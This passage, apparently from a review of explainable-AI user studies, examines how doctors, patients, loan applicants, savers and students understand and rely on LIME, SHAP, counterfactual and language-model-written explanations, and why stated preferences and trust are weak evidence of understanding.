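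Patients and doctors may differ too. According to the news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study based on clinical scenarios found that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The patient group reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual reasoning. Patients often wonder what could have turned out differently, but this group was only imagining a diagnosis, and people who have received one may want different things.

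Among the heart staff, more people saw a way to act on the SHAP chart than on the counterfactuals. Unlike a loan applicant, who acts by changing the inputs, a doctor first has to decide which patient to call and what to investigate, and a chart of the main contributors can help with that. For choosing a treatment, however, six participants saw potential in the counterfactuals and four in the SHAP chart.

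Misreading an explanation could do the most harm in decisions about treatment. One cardiologist said the counterfactuals showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue to lower the patient's risk", but they showed only which blood values would have lowered the model's estimate. A treatment that removed NT-proBNP from the blood without helping the heart would lower the estimate and leave the patient just as ill. Another cardiologist would have taken the SHAP chart into account when setting doses of medication, which could lead to a similar error.

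Their colleagues saw the danger of mistaking a pattern in the model for a cause in the body. The internist pointed out that doctors cannot influence NT-proBNP directly. A cardiologist worried that the table might prompt someone to give a transfusion to raise a patient's haemoglobin, which would be the wrong step, and also objected to an implausible sodium level in one scenario. Medical training therefore protected some readers from this mistake, but not all. A patient reading the same table would be much less likely to notice the problem.

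### Effort

Seven of the 15 heart staff complained that the counterfactual table took too long to read, mostly because it had so many digits. Nobody said this about the SHAP chart or the rule. Eight participants wanted to combine explanations, and one suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and the counterfactuals on a click. Haas and colleagues recommend this layered design, which suits busy clinicians. However, participants in the Explanation Navigator interviews had three explanations on one screen and still tended to rely on a favourite.

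Other clinicians' comments suggest that the amount of explanation should depend on the case and the reader. In the interviews about AI alerts, a nurse thought a complex explanation was less necessary for a prediction of when a patient was likely to change beds than for a diagnosis that might be confused with another disease. A senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more than experienced staff did. However, junior staff are also less able to recognise a bad explanation.

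*Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a student thesis about a hypothetical brain tumour, found that patients preferred long descriptions of how the disease worked, while doctors preferred brief statements of cause. Patients may be more willing to read long explanations because they usually have one diagnosis to think about, and a doctor may have dozens of patients.

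Non-specialists do not always prefer the simplest explanation, though designers often assume they do. Ramon and colleagues found that consumers tolerated moderately complex explanations, with six features rather than three. In the credit risk survey by Liedeker and colleagues, people thought that a single feature gave too little detail. The heart staff ranked the shortest explanation, the two-part rule, last on average.

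Meza Martínez examined the same assumption by redesigning explanations with users. The dissertation covers LIME, SHAP, Anchors and the counterfactual program DiCE, all applied to credit decisions. Meza Martínez revised how each explanation looked over three rounds of user feedback, then tested the final versions in a laboratory, recording participants' eye movements, ratings of satisfaction and usefulness, rankings and interview comments. Participants did not always prefer the simple explanations, even after every type had been redesigned for readability.

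Eye tracking records where people look without relying on their memory or politeness. It can show, for example, that readers never looked at the baseline. It is harder to tell why they looked at something, because a long look at one bar might mean that it was interesting or confusing, and a quick glance might mean that the reader understood it at once or gave up. Interviews help separate these possibilities, but gaze data and opinions together still do not show whether the reader drew the right conclusion.

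### Why preference is weak evidence of understanding

Self-reports fail most obviously when people don't know that they have made a mistake. Someone who mistakes three what-if scenarios for a description of a patient's recovery may find the table clear and sincerely rate it highly, but they are rating their own misreading. Haas and colleagues found such errors because participants talked through what they saw, and a questionnaire alone would probably have missed them.

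Questions can also lead people to read more into an explanation than it contains. When the interviewers asked what the SHAP chart revealed about the prediction's reliability, nine of the 15 participants responded positively. The chart shows how the model arrived at its estimate, not how often such estimates are right. A cardiologist might usefully notice an absurd contribution and become suspicious, but a model can give plausible weight to NT-proBNP and still be wrong about the patient.

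High ratings don't guarantee that people would use an explanation. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* found that medical experts rated the AI's explanations highly for plausibility, comprehensibility and completeness but were unwilling to use them when presenting a case to a colleague. When these experts wrote their own explanations, they often combined several kinds of reasoning, such as listing the symptoms that supported a diagnosis and adding that the case was typical.

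Rankings also depend on which explanations are compared. SHAP ranked first among the three that Haas and colleagues offered. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* included an explanation in clinical terms. Its 63 surgeons and physicians, who had all prescribed blood products before operations, were more willing to accept the system's advice with the clinical explanation than with SHAP's results or no explanation. Accepting advice doesn't show understanding either, but the result suggests that clinicians may like SHAP charts mainly in comparison with tables and rules.

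Finally, readers cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose a programming error swapped the bars in the refused applicant's waterfall plot, so that income had −7 and debt had −5. The chart would still add up to 32 and would be as clear and quick to read as the correct one. An applicant who thought their income was the main problem might well prefer it.

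## Experiments in which people must make a decision

People usually see an explanation because they have a decision to make, such as whether to grant a loan, refer a patient or accept an investment plan. An explanation might help them understand the model's output, make them more willing to follow it, or help them reject it when it is wrong. Researchers often treat these outcomes as the same, although each can occur without the others.

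Suppose a clerk at the lender typed the refused applicant's debt as 12 instead of 2. With the correct figure, the applicant would score 47, well above the pass mark of 38. A loan officer could read the waterfall plot correctly, see that debt took 7 points off the score, and refuse the loan because the chart looks reasonable. That officer understands the output but wrongly follows it. A colleague who can't read the bars might still notice "debt = 12" on the plot, remember a different figure from the applicant's bank statement, and approve the loan.

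When people can only accept or overrule a yes-or-no recommendation, their accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,f+(1-p)\,r$$

where *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *f* is the share of right ones that people follow, and *r* is the share of wrong ones that they reject. Someone who accepts everything has an *f* of 1 and an *r* of 0, so their accuracy is simply *p*. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy just by making people more obedient. People can err in the other direction too. CNIL's *Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection authority, describes some research in which people accept algorithms' advice too readily and other research in which they dismiss it too readily.

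### Predicting the AI's answer and deciding with its help

Researchers often assume explanations that do well in forward simulation will also improve decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested this assumption in two online experiments with American adults from Mechanical Turk, and reported the results in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020).

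Participants saw photographs of 24 meals and decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI got 75 percent of the answers right and explained its answers with either four photographs of meals it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Neither type of explanation is LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual, so the results are more informative about how to test explanations than about those techniques.

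In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer after reading the meal's true fat content. In the second, 102 people answered the question themselves. Eighteen of them had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, with a different kind of explanation for each half of the meals.

| | Similar photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
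| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Participants who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding with the AI's help** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Participants who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

A designer who ran only the first experiment would conclude that photographs and ingredient lists were equally informative and that people liked the photographs better. In the second experiment, people caught many more of the AI's mistakes with photographs, but preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

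Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference. People who have to predict the AI's answer must study its explanation, and 61 percent of them said the ingredient lists took more thought. People making their own decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and the researchers suspect that this happened more often with the lists. The tasks also require different reasoning. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Someone deciding about the fat content only has to notice that the photographs show the wrong food, but someone predicting the AI's answer must also work out how the mistake will affect that answer.

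Explanations improved decisions overall. People were right 46 percent of the time without the AI, 68 percent with its recommendations and 74 percent with explanations as well. But someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75 percent of the time. The published comparison on wrong recommendations leaves out the people who saw no explanations, so it is unclear whether either kind of explanation helped people catch mistakes or the lists merely made them catch fewer.

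Average accuracy can even favour the explanation that leads people to miss more of the AI's errors. With the percentages in the table, people using photographs are right about 74 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for people using lists. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time and people behaved in the same way, those using lists would be more accurate, at 78 percent to 77, although they would still miss more of the AI's errors. The lists' three-point advantage on correct recommendations could be due to chance, but the example shows why a study should report results separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

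Liao and colleagues say forward simulation doesn't measure whether people can tell from an explanation how uncertain a model is. They suggest asking people directly whether a prediction is uncertain, since someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know when it is likely to fail.

### Savers and automated financial advice

European law requires companies that recommend a life insurance plan to give reasons based on the client's characteristics, so the client can make an informed decision. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, tested whether such reasons help. They first asked non-expert users and consumer-protection regulators in France what they wanted explained, then built Robex, a simplified robo-adviser (a program that recommends investments). In a large experiment, some people saw only its recommendations,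 and others also saw feature-based explanations in either a more text-based or a more graphical version.

In the experiment by Bertrand and colleagues, the explanations improved neither users' understanding nor their appropriate reliance, which means following good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. The more textual version increased trust, sometimes to users' detriment. The result is particularly useful because the experiment measured understanding as well as reliance. Researchers who measured only trust could have concluded that the textual version was a success.

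Participants in an experiment may not care much about an imaginary portfolio. For *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (2026), Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi ran a randomised trial with real clients of a French robo-adviser. The program gave each client a risk score from 2 (mostly a fund with protected capital) to 10 (entirely shares). Clients could accept the score or choose another. Over 105 days, 3,856 people signed 4,645 contracts. About 87 percent of the clients had little financial experience.

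Half of the contracts came with a bar chart of factors such as investment horizon and attitude to risk. Clients accepted the recommended score in 55.3 percent of cases with the chart and 54.6 percent without it, a difference well within the margin of error of about three points. The chart also made no difference to how often clients opened the page where they could change their score. Clients on phones accepted the recommendation more often than clients on computers, with or without a chart.

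Many clients seem to have made up their minds beforehand. Of those who changed the recommended score, 79 percent chose more risk, and about three-quarters of those who changed a recommended 8 chose 10. An explanation of the 8 was unlikely to influence someone who had come to buy shares.

The chart was also unusual because it described the typical client with a given score, so everyone with a 9 saw the same bars. A client who planned to withdraw the money soon might have noticed that this was atypical for their score, but could not have learned how their own answers produced it. The chart may also have been hard to read, and nobody tested whether clients understood it. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues say that the bars represent importance, but the ends of the scale had labels such as "short-term" and "long-term", so a client could easily have taken a long bar to mean a long horizon.

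The trial is therefore strong evidence that this chart did not make people follow the advice, at least among those who signed a contract. It offers no evidence on whether clients should have followed the advice, because it had no independent measure of the right portfolio for each person.

An earlier laboratory result was more favourable. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), Ben David, Resheff and Tron found that after a financial algorithm failed, fewer people abandoned it if they had received more elaborate explanations, based either on its features or on its accuracy. A company would welcome this, but higher adoption doesn't show whether customers decided well, because staying is wise only if the failure was bad luck rather than a sign of a poor model.

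### Doctors who receive advice

In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), 157 British general practitioners (GPs) read descriptions of 20 patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and said how inclined they were to refer the patient to a specialist. They then saw an algorithm's risk estimate, without an explanation, and could revise their answers. Their inclination changed 26 percent of the time, but they reversed their referral decision only 3 percent of the time.

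According to Rago and colleagues, a 2023 follow-up by Pálfi and others tested whether an explanation would make the algorithm more persuasive. GPs saw a chart of how much weight the algorithm gave each feature in each prediction, but the chart did not increase their trust in the tool or their use of its advice. Pálfi and others speculated that the GPs had found the chart hard to understand. That is plausible, since medical students struggled with SHAP percentages in the later QCancer experiment. But the GPs could also have understood the chart and seen no reason in it to change their minds.

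Intensive-care doctors were more open to a model's advice, though not to its explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 of them to set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The cases came from real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For some patients, doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw what doctors had prescribed in similar cases, an AI's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose.

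Doctors changed the fluid dose they had prescribed without advice by an average of 90 millilitres an hour when they saw only the AI's recommendation, and by 85 when they also saw an explanation. The average change in the other drug was the same in both conditions. Doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 out of 5 and senior doctors at 1.97. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. The doctors rated only usefulness, and nobody tested their comprehension, though Rago and colleagues describe this result as a finding about self-reported understanding.

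The explanation may have been uninformative. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended doses for each. Its explanation listed the five features on which the patient most resembled the group's typical member. This showed why the patient belonged in the group, but not why the group should receive that dose. A doctor who read it like a LIME or SHAP chart would have misread it. Several doctors commented that the listed features made little physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma, because an AI can be valuable for finding patterns that doctors miss, but doctors may not accept an explanation based on an unfamiliar pattern.

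### Rejecting wrong advice

None of these three studies of doctors shows whether explanations help people overrule a model that is wrong. To test that, researchers need recommendations they know are bad. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) had five specialists score antidepressants for fictional patients. They then showed clinicians either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring drug as the AI's recommendation. According to Nagendran and colleagues' summary, explanations did not protect clinicians from the bad recommendations.

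In another experiment, on a non-medical task, people moved further towards an AI's answer when it came with an explanation. Whether the explanation was good or poor made no difference. If people are reassured simply by being given reasons, explanations will make them follow the AI more often without making them better at rejecting its wrong answers.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation, tested four types of explanation, including a list of the five most important features. Doctors in intensive care often disagree about the right dose, which makes such tests difficult, so the researchers invented recommendations that were far too high or far too low. They acknowledge that such extreme doses could make doctors look better at stopping unsafe treatment than they are. Doctors would need more help from a chart to notice a dose that was only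 slightly wrong.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a positive medical result, but one of its comparisons shows why such gains are hard to interpret. Participants who saw each feature's contribution to an AI's prediction recommended a confirmatory test for 51 percent of negative cases, compared with 30 percent for participants using the Centor score, an established checklist of symptoms. The extra tests could reflect sensible caution or needless doubt. The two groups also saw different predictions, one from the AI and the other from the checklist, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. The differences between the study's three types of explanation were not significant.

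In another study that Nagendran and colleagues cite, physicians who were not experts in reading chest X-rays became more accurate when AI advice came with explanations, but experts did not. The benefit came from correct advice, so it is evidence only that the non-experts followed correct advice more often. That is still useful to a hospital with a reliable model and too few radiologists.

There is less evidence on counterfactuals, partly because most research has focused on feature-based explanations (Cau and Spano, 2025, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*). Wang and Yin found no sign that counterfactuals helped people trust a model that predicts reoffending to the right degree. In the Dutch house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, interval-based counterfactuals could make people more willing to let the model decide, but people can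 do that without understanding any of the explanations.

### Inferring understanding from decisions

A doctor who keeps the original dose after seeing an explanation may have misunderstood it, ignored it, or understood it and found it irrelevant. The intensive-care doctors spent an average of 83 seconds on each patient when the recommendation came with an explanation and 79 seconds when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that many barely looked at the list of features, but it doesn't show whether they would have understood it if they had tried.

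Asking people what they are thinking as they decide can change how they decide. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people, mostly graduate students, talk through the meal decisions. Eight preferred the explanations with photographs, like most people in the prediction experiment and unlike most people who had made the same decisions silently. The researchers suspect that talking made participants examine explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. Comprehension questions between decisions could have the same effect.

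It would be safer to ask those questions after the last decision, with the explanation back on screen. A loan officer who had approved or refused 20 applicants could then say what a bar of −7 for debt means and whether it shows how much the score would rise if the debt fell to 8. If officers answered correctly but had made no better decisions than colleagues without charts, clearer charts would probably not help them. If they answered wrongly, the lender would have a reason to redesign the charts or train them.

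## Trials of plain-language and interactive versions

If people misread a LIME or SHAP chart because of its layout, they should understand the same numbers better as sentences or in an interactive display. Researchers have built several such versions, and participants have usually rated them higher than the standard charts. Few trials tested whether people also understood more, and most of those found small or uncertain gains. The Explanation Navigator produced large gains, but it did more than change the presentation, because it added information about which questions a chart could not answer.

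Most of these trials also changed what the explanation contained, so they give only a rough idea of how much confusion comes from the display.

### Replacing the chart with a paragraph

In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) asked 56 people to rate a LIME chart and a paragraph written by the language model Llama 3. Both explained why a predictive model had placed someone's fitness-tracker data in a "negative well-being" group. The participants came from a university mailing list and the researchers' own networks. Thirty-nine had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so some may have known a good deal about machine learning.

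The ratings of practical quality ran from −3 to 3 and averaged four judgments: how supportive, easy, efficient and clear the explanation was.

| | LIME chart | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one version (25 saw LIME, 31 the paragraph) | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Everyone saw both versions | −0.16 | 1.00 |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. Seeing the chart and the plain paragraph together probably exaggerated it, since the chart looks more confusing beside the paragraph. Health app users would normally see just one version, so the first comparison is more realistic. The averages in that comparison had margins of error of about half a point, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

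The study had no questions with right answers, so it provides no evidence on objective comprehension. Paraschou and colleagues gave Llama 3 the person's data, the model's output and a few LIME explanations of other cases. Llama 3 then estimated the importance of each feature itself, so the paragraph was not simply LIME's output in words.

*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) reports a cleaner comparison, in which two groups received the same rule-based explanations, one as text and the other in visual form. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The features had no meaningful names, and participants said that real names and a familiar setting, such as a loan application, would have made the explanations much easier to understand. In the QCancer study, the evidence in favour of text came only from self-ratings.

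Some of the support for text explanations comes from specialists judging what would help non-specialists. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), a language model turned SHAP values into short narratives. Data scientists agreed in 91.7 percent of cases that the narratives would help non-specialists understand a prediction easily and confidently. Participants who were not data scientists complained that the narratives covered too few features.

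### Feedback for students

In *illuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) used language models to turn explanations into advice. Their predictive model used 45 measures of a student's behaviour in the first five weeks of an online course, such as the number of study sessions, to estimate whether the student would pass. They explained its predictions with LIME and two counterfactual methods. One counterfactual method searches for features that must be present or absent for the prediction to stay the same. The other searches for the smallest set of LIME features that would reverse the prediction if they changed.

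All three methods used the same template. It had slots for descriptions of the model being explained, its features, the explanation method and the course, followed by the method's importance scores and the student's own figures. A final slot held instructions based on a theory of how people explain things. One set, for example, told the language model to prefer causes that were unusual, recent and under the student's control. The language model then produced a short report.

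A second template turned the report into a message of up to 200 words in the tone of a comforting professor. The message had to state the learning goal, describe the explanation's findings and recommend two actions for particular weeks of the course, without mentioning the prediction. Neither template required a standard counterfactual sentence, such as "with two more study sessions, the prediction would have been a pass".

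Swamy and colleagues tested the messages with 114 university students recruited through Prolific, who were asked to treat the explanations as being about their own courses. Students compared four explanations at a time, each with a graph; three came from the language model and one was a standard version. They report that students preferred the language model's explanations 89.52 percent of the time. Students choosing at random would have done so 75 percent of the time, so the preference is real but less one-sided than it sounds.

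Students also rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- **Usefulness:** whether it helped them understand the prediction.
- **Trustworthiness:** whether it let them judge if they should trust the suggestions.
- **Actionability:** whether it helped them decide how to improve.
- **Completeness:** whether it had enough detail.
- **Conciseness:** whether every detail was necessary.

Students gave the standard explanations an average usefulness rating of 3.59, compared with 4.18 for messages that explained why one outcome had occurred instead of another. These messages also included course topics and study advice, so students may have been rating the advice more than the explanation.

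The study's reported performance improvements of 13.5 to 20.7 percent, depending on the explanation method, came from a simulation. Each student chose an action for the following week, such as studying more regularly. The researchers then raised the matching features in simulated student data and reran a predictive model. No real student studied differently or took a test. Clicking on more videos without watching them might also improve a student's predicted performance.

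### Claims the numbers do not support

A language model can write a clear message that goes beyond the explanation it started from. Suppose it turns the refused loan applicant's waterfall plot into this: "Your debt was the main reason for the refusal. Paying off 4 thousand would add 7 points and make you a safer borrower." The last sentence over-interprets the plot in two familiar ways, since the real gain is 6 points and the plot has no evidence about real-world risk. People might make these mistakes when looking at the chart, but in the message they would read them as facts.

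The sample paragraph in *Mind the XAI Gap* has a similar problem. It says that a person's low activity "may be contributing to their negative well-being", which treats a pattern in the model as a cause in the person's life.

Swamy and colleagues give a more serious example, in which three language models explained the same prediction. The student was predicted to pass with 99.74 percent confidence. The week 5 figures were low, at 0.09 for study sessions and 0.04 for video clicks on the scale the model used. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 described them as low, but Llama 3 described the student's engagement as high and praised it in its final message. The explanation method had given week 5 sessions the top importance score of 1.0, so Llama 3 may have treated the importance score as the feature's value.

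GPT-4o read the figures correctly but told the student that the low engagement was "concerning", even though the model predicted that the student was almost certain to pass. The importance scores had no plus or minus signs, so they did not show whether low engagement had counted for or against the student.

The researchers had tried to check for errors like these. Three experts answered yes-or-no questions about 315 reports, such as whether the text used the model's prediction correctly and relied only on the results of the explanation method. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on about 95 percent of answers in a shared sample, so the researchers used it to grade the rest, including its own work. On separate questions about the final messages, Llama 3 averaged 0.998 out of 1 with the same explanation method that produced the mistaken praise, so a nearly perfect score does not guarantee that a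 message is accurate.

Paraschou and colleagues compared Llama 3's ranking of the features with LIME's in 20 cases. The correlation was 0.92 when Llama 3 had seen several LIME examples and 0.01, or almost no relationship, when it had seen none. This comparison covers only the importance scores. An explanation can still contain a false sentence when the ranking is correct, and the researchers left checking for factual errors to future work.

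Fixed templates avoid some of the risk because the program cannot invent a reason. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* used them to turn SHAP values into sentences, but a badly worded template would still mislead every reader. A person could also check each text. One data scientist quoted in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* found it easier to check a story against the numbers than to write one. Checking every text would be practical for a doctor's report but expensive for a lender that sends thousands of refusals.

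### Whether fluent text makes people follow a model

An unsupported claim does more harm if good writing makes people believe it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*) tested how written explanations affected students in science and technology subjects. The explanations were reasons language models gave for their own answers, so the results show how people react to fluent text, not how well they understand LIME or SHAP output put into words.

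In the first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles in three steps. They got 37.0 percent right on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation, either a text or a heatmap. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

Two larger experiments, with 100 and 80 students, compared different kinds of help, one on visual puzzles and the other on written logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of every ten questions. The table compares groups of 20 students who saw either a written explanation or the AI's probability for each possible answer.

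| | Puzzles: text | Puzzles: probabilities | Logic questions: text | Logic questions: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 84.2% | 75.8% | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 16.2% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, students given text seemed to correct the AI less often, but the differences across the four kinds of help were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The two groups also received answers from different AI models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

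Students who saw text explanations got 72.5 percent of the logic questions right, while those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5 percent right. Even with the explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that text suits verbal problems better than visual ones. A student can also find the flaw in a written argument by checking each step against the question, but a loan applicant who reads that debt took 7 points off the score has nothing to check that claim against. The benefit on logic questions may therefore not extend to written versions of LIME or SHAP.

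*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a less favourable result for written explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overruled wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people more willing to agree, but there was no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

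### Adding context and controls

Designers can also keep the contribution chart and add support for newcomers. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, tested this approach with 80 people who knew little about AI or insurance. Participants advised a fictional customer on the price of her car insurance. The interface showed each SHAP contribution on its own card, in green if it lowered the price and red if it raised it.

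One group received extra context. An introduction explained how the system set prices and how to read the cards, each card had a sentence from an insurance expert on why the feature mattered, and one card stated that the system did not use gender. A second group could explore the explanation by sorting the cards and looking up the price for other values of a feature. A third group had both additions, and a fourth had neither.

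| Version of the cards | Correct answers, out of 22 | Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Both additions raised satisfaction significantly. Context also raised the test score by an average of 1.15 points, but this was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Part of that gain may come from participants looking up answers, since the introduction explained what information the system used and some questions were about this.

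Exploration did not improve the score, but the test was poorly suited to detecting an improvement. The questions covered which features affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether they would affect another person differently. None covered what her price would be with a different car, the kind of question the exploration tool could answer.

Bove and colleagues contrast their findings with those of a 2019 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and others, in which interactive controls improved objective comprehension but not satisfaction. Bove's team suggests that people expect so little openness from insurers that almost any explanation satisfies them.

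An earlier online pilot, *Contextualising local explanations for non-expert users* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2021), had found only preliminary signs that context improved understanding. In her doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), Bove concludes more firmly that context and exploration make such explanations more intelligible. However, she counts satisfaction as part of intelligibility, and for exploration the 2022 experiment provides evidence only of greater satisfaction.

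Chromik combined text with interaction in a prototype called SHAPRap. It had a coloured table of loan requests like the one in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, with box plots showing how the same feature values had contributed in other cases. Warning symbols marked unusual contributions, and users could point at any item to see a sentence explaining it.

Sixteen people with graduate degrees, four of whom had practical experience of machine learning, tried the prototype. Several praised the simple language. After exploring it for 10 to 15 minutes, they predicted the model's output for six loan requests, and six people did worse than random guessing. Eleven thought they understood at least which features mattered more than others, but only six of those eleven beat random guessing. Simple sentences and plenty of controls were therefore not enough for many of these well-educated readers. Nobody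 used a plain SHAP chart for comparison, so the trial cannot show whether the additions helped.

In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) gave 18 people without machine learning expertise two interfaces for the same model. Both let participants change the inputs and watch the prediction change. One also showed a SHAP bar chart and a force plot, while the other showed a diagram of which variables influenced which. A typical task was to lower a predicted house price from 35,000 to 25,000 dollars with the fewest and smallest changes possible.

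With the diagram, participants changed variables that had no effect an average of 3.00 times, compared with 5.68 times with SHAP, a significant drop of 47 percent. They rated their understanding of the model at 6.11 out of 7 with the diagram and 4.34 with SHAP. But they did not finish significantly faster or make significantly fewer changes overall, because they spent more effort trying out the variables that mattered.

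The fall in wasted changes is an objective gain, but it doesn't show that a better display makes SHAP easier to understand, because the diagram contained different information. For example, it included which variables could not affect the price once others were fixed. Participants using SHAP tried some of these variables even though the chart gave them zero importance, partly because they thought the variables might matter later. This was wrong in this task, but reasonable. In the loan example, an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8 has a SHAP contribution of zero for debt because the baseline case has the same debt, yet cutting that debt to 4 would still raise the score from 38 to 44.

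## What organisations and developers actually give people

Participants in most experiments read explanations that researchers prepared with some care, but a bank's customer or a clinic's patient reads whatever a developer has put together, perhaps in a hurry. Many developers can run LIME or SHAP on their models, but far fewer have learned to write for the people those models affect.

### Explanations written by developers

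Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 graduate students in a course on building machine learning products to explain a medical device to its users and patients. Sixty-three percent had experience in data science from a job, internship or research, and 51 percent had similar experience in software engineering. The students had received four hours of teaching on explanations, mostly about technical methods such as LIME and Anchors.

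The device was fictional but similar to commercial ones. It graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), using a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Nurses or volunteers would use it at mobile clinics and in patients' homes. The students received a trained model and had about eight hours to create web pages with general information about the device and an explanation of one patient's result.

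The students also had to follow a policy. In the first semester, the researchers randomly assigned 124 students to six versions of the policy. The short versions were one sentence requiring plain language and clear explanations of outcomes. The long versions added a list of specific requirements, such as describing the device's limitations and writing at an eighth-grade reading level. Each version gave its purpose as human-AI collaboration or human dignity, or gave no purpose. In the second semester, 70 students received the long policy and were graded on how well they followed it.

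Stating a purpose in the policy had no detectable effect, and the longer list raised compliance only slightly. Students tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not their policy required it. They rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although all six versions of the policy required them to.

Grading improved compliance with most requirements, but only 20 percent of the graded students reported which personal data the device had used, and 47 percent gave a way to report misuse or harm. Grading may not account for all of the improvement, because the graded students also knew they were writing for nurses and patients, whereas the ungraded students had chosen their own audience.

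The explanations remained poor in both semesters. Nahar and colleagues judged that people without machine learning expertise would probably not understand 88 percent of the solutions. Many used terms such as "kappa" and "confusion matrix". Almost half of the explanations of a patient's result highlighted parts of the eye but gave no reason why those parts mattered.

A smaller number, including 7 percent of the explanations of individual results, would have baffled experts too. One was a SHAP waterfall plot with features such as "image_embedding_973". An image embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, and a single number in the list usually has no meaning a person could recognise. A patient could find the longest bar and add up the contributions correctly, as the house-price quizzes required, without learning anything about their eyes.

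The researchers made these judgments themselves, and no patients or nurses read the pages. Two raters agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 40 solutions, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently but not that patients would have been confused. The researchers had interviewed patients and medical professionals beforehand but accept that they may have been more critical than ordinary users. The students had no access to the doctors or designers who might help on a commercial product.

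The students were poor judges of their own work. In the first semester, they often claimed to have met requirements they had plainly missed. Almost all of them said that writing clearly was difficult, and one objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts". They did not mention how hard it is to know what a patient or nurse would want explained. A company that lets its developers assess their own explanations could easily have the same problem.

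One of the better explanations told the patient that the scan showed a serious form of retinopathy, described what the disease does to the eye and urged them to see a specialist. The clinical professionals the researchers had spoken to preferred less information than even the better explanations contained. Nahar and colleagues suggest giving only the result, the personal data used, the next step and a contact for questions. By that standard, a good patient handout needs no LIME image, SHAP chart or counterfactual. This makes sense for a screening test that a specialist will follow up, but someone refused a loan may get no second opinion and needs enough information to challenge the decision.

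### What real customers have received

There is little evidence here on whether working products do better. Nahar and colleagues include an example from a commercial retinopathy device and call its explanations limited. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (Leben, 2023) retells a 2016 newspaper story about Joseph, a Californian who was refused a credit card despite an excellent credit score of 820. The bank told him in a letter that it had based the decision partly on another score, from a company called SageStream. Joseph asked the company how it had calculated the score but got no satisfactory answer.

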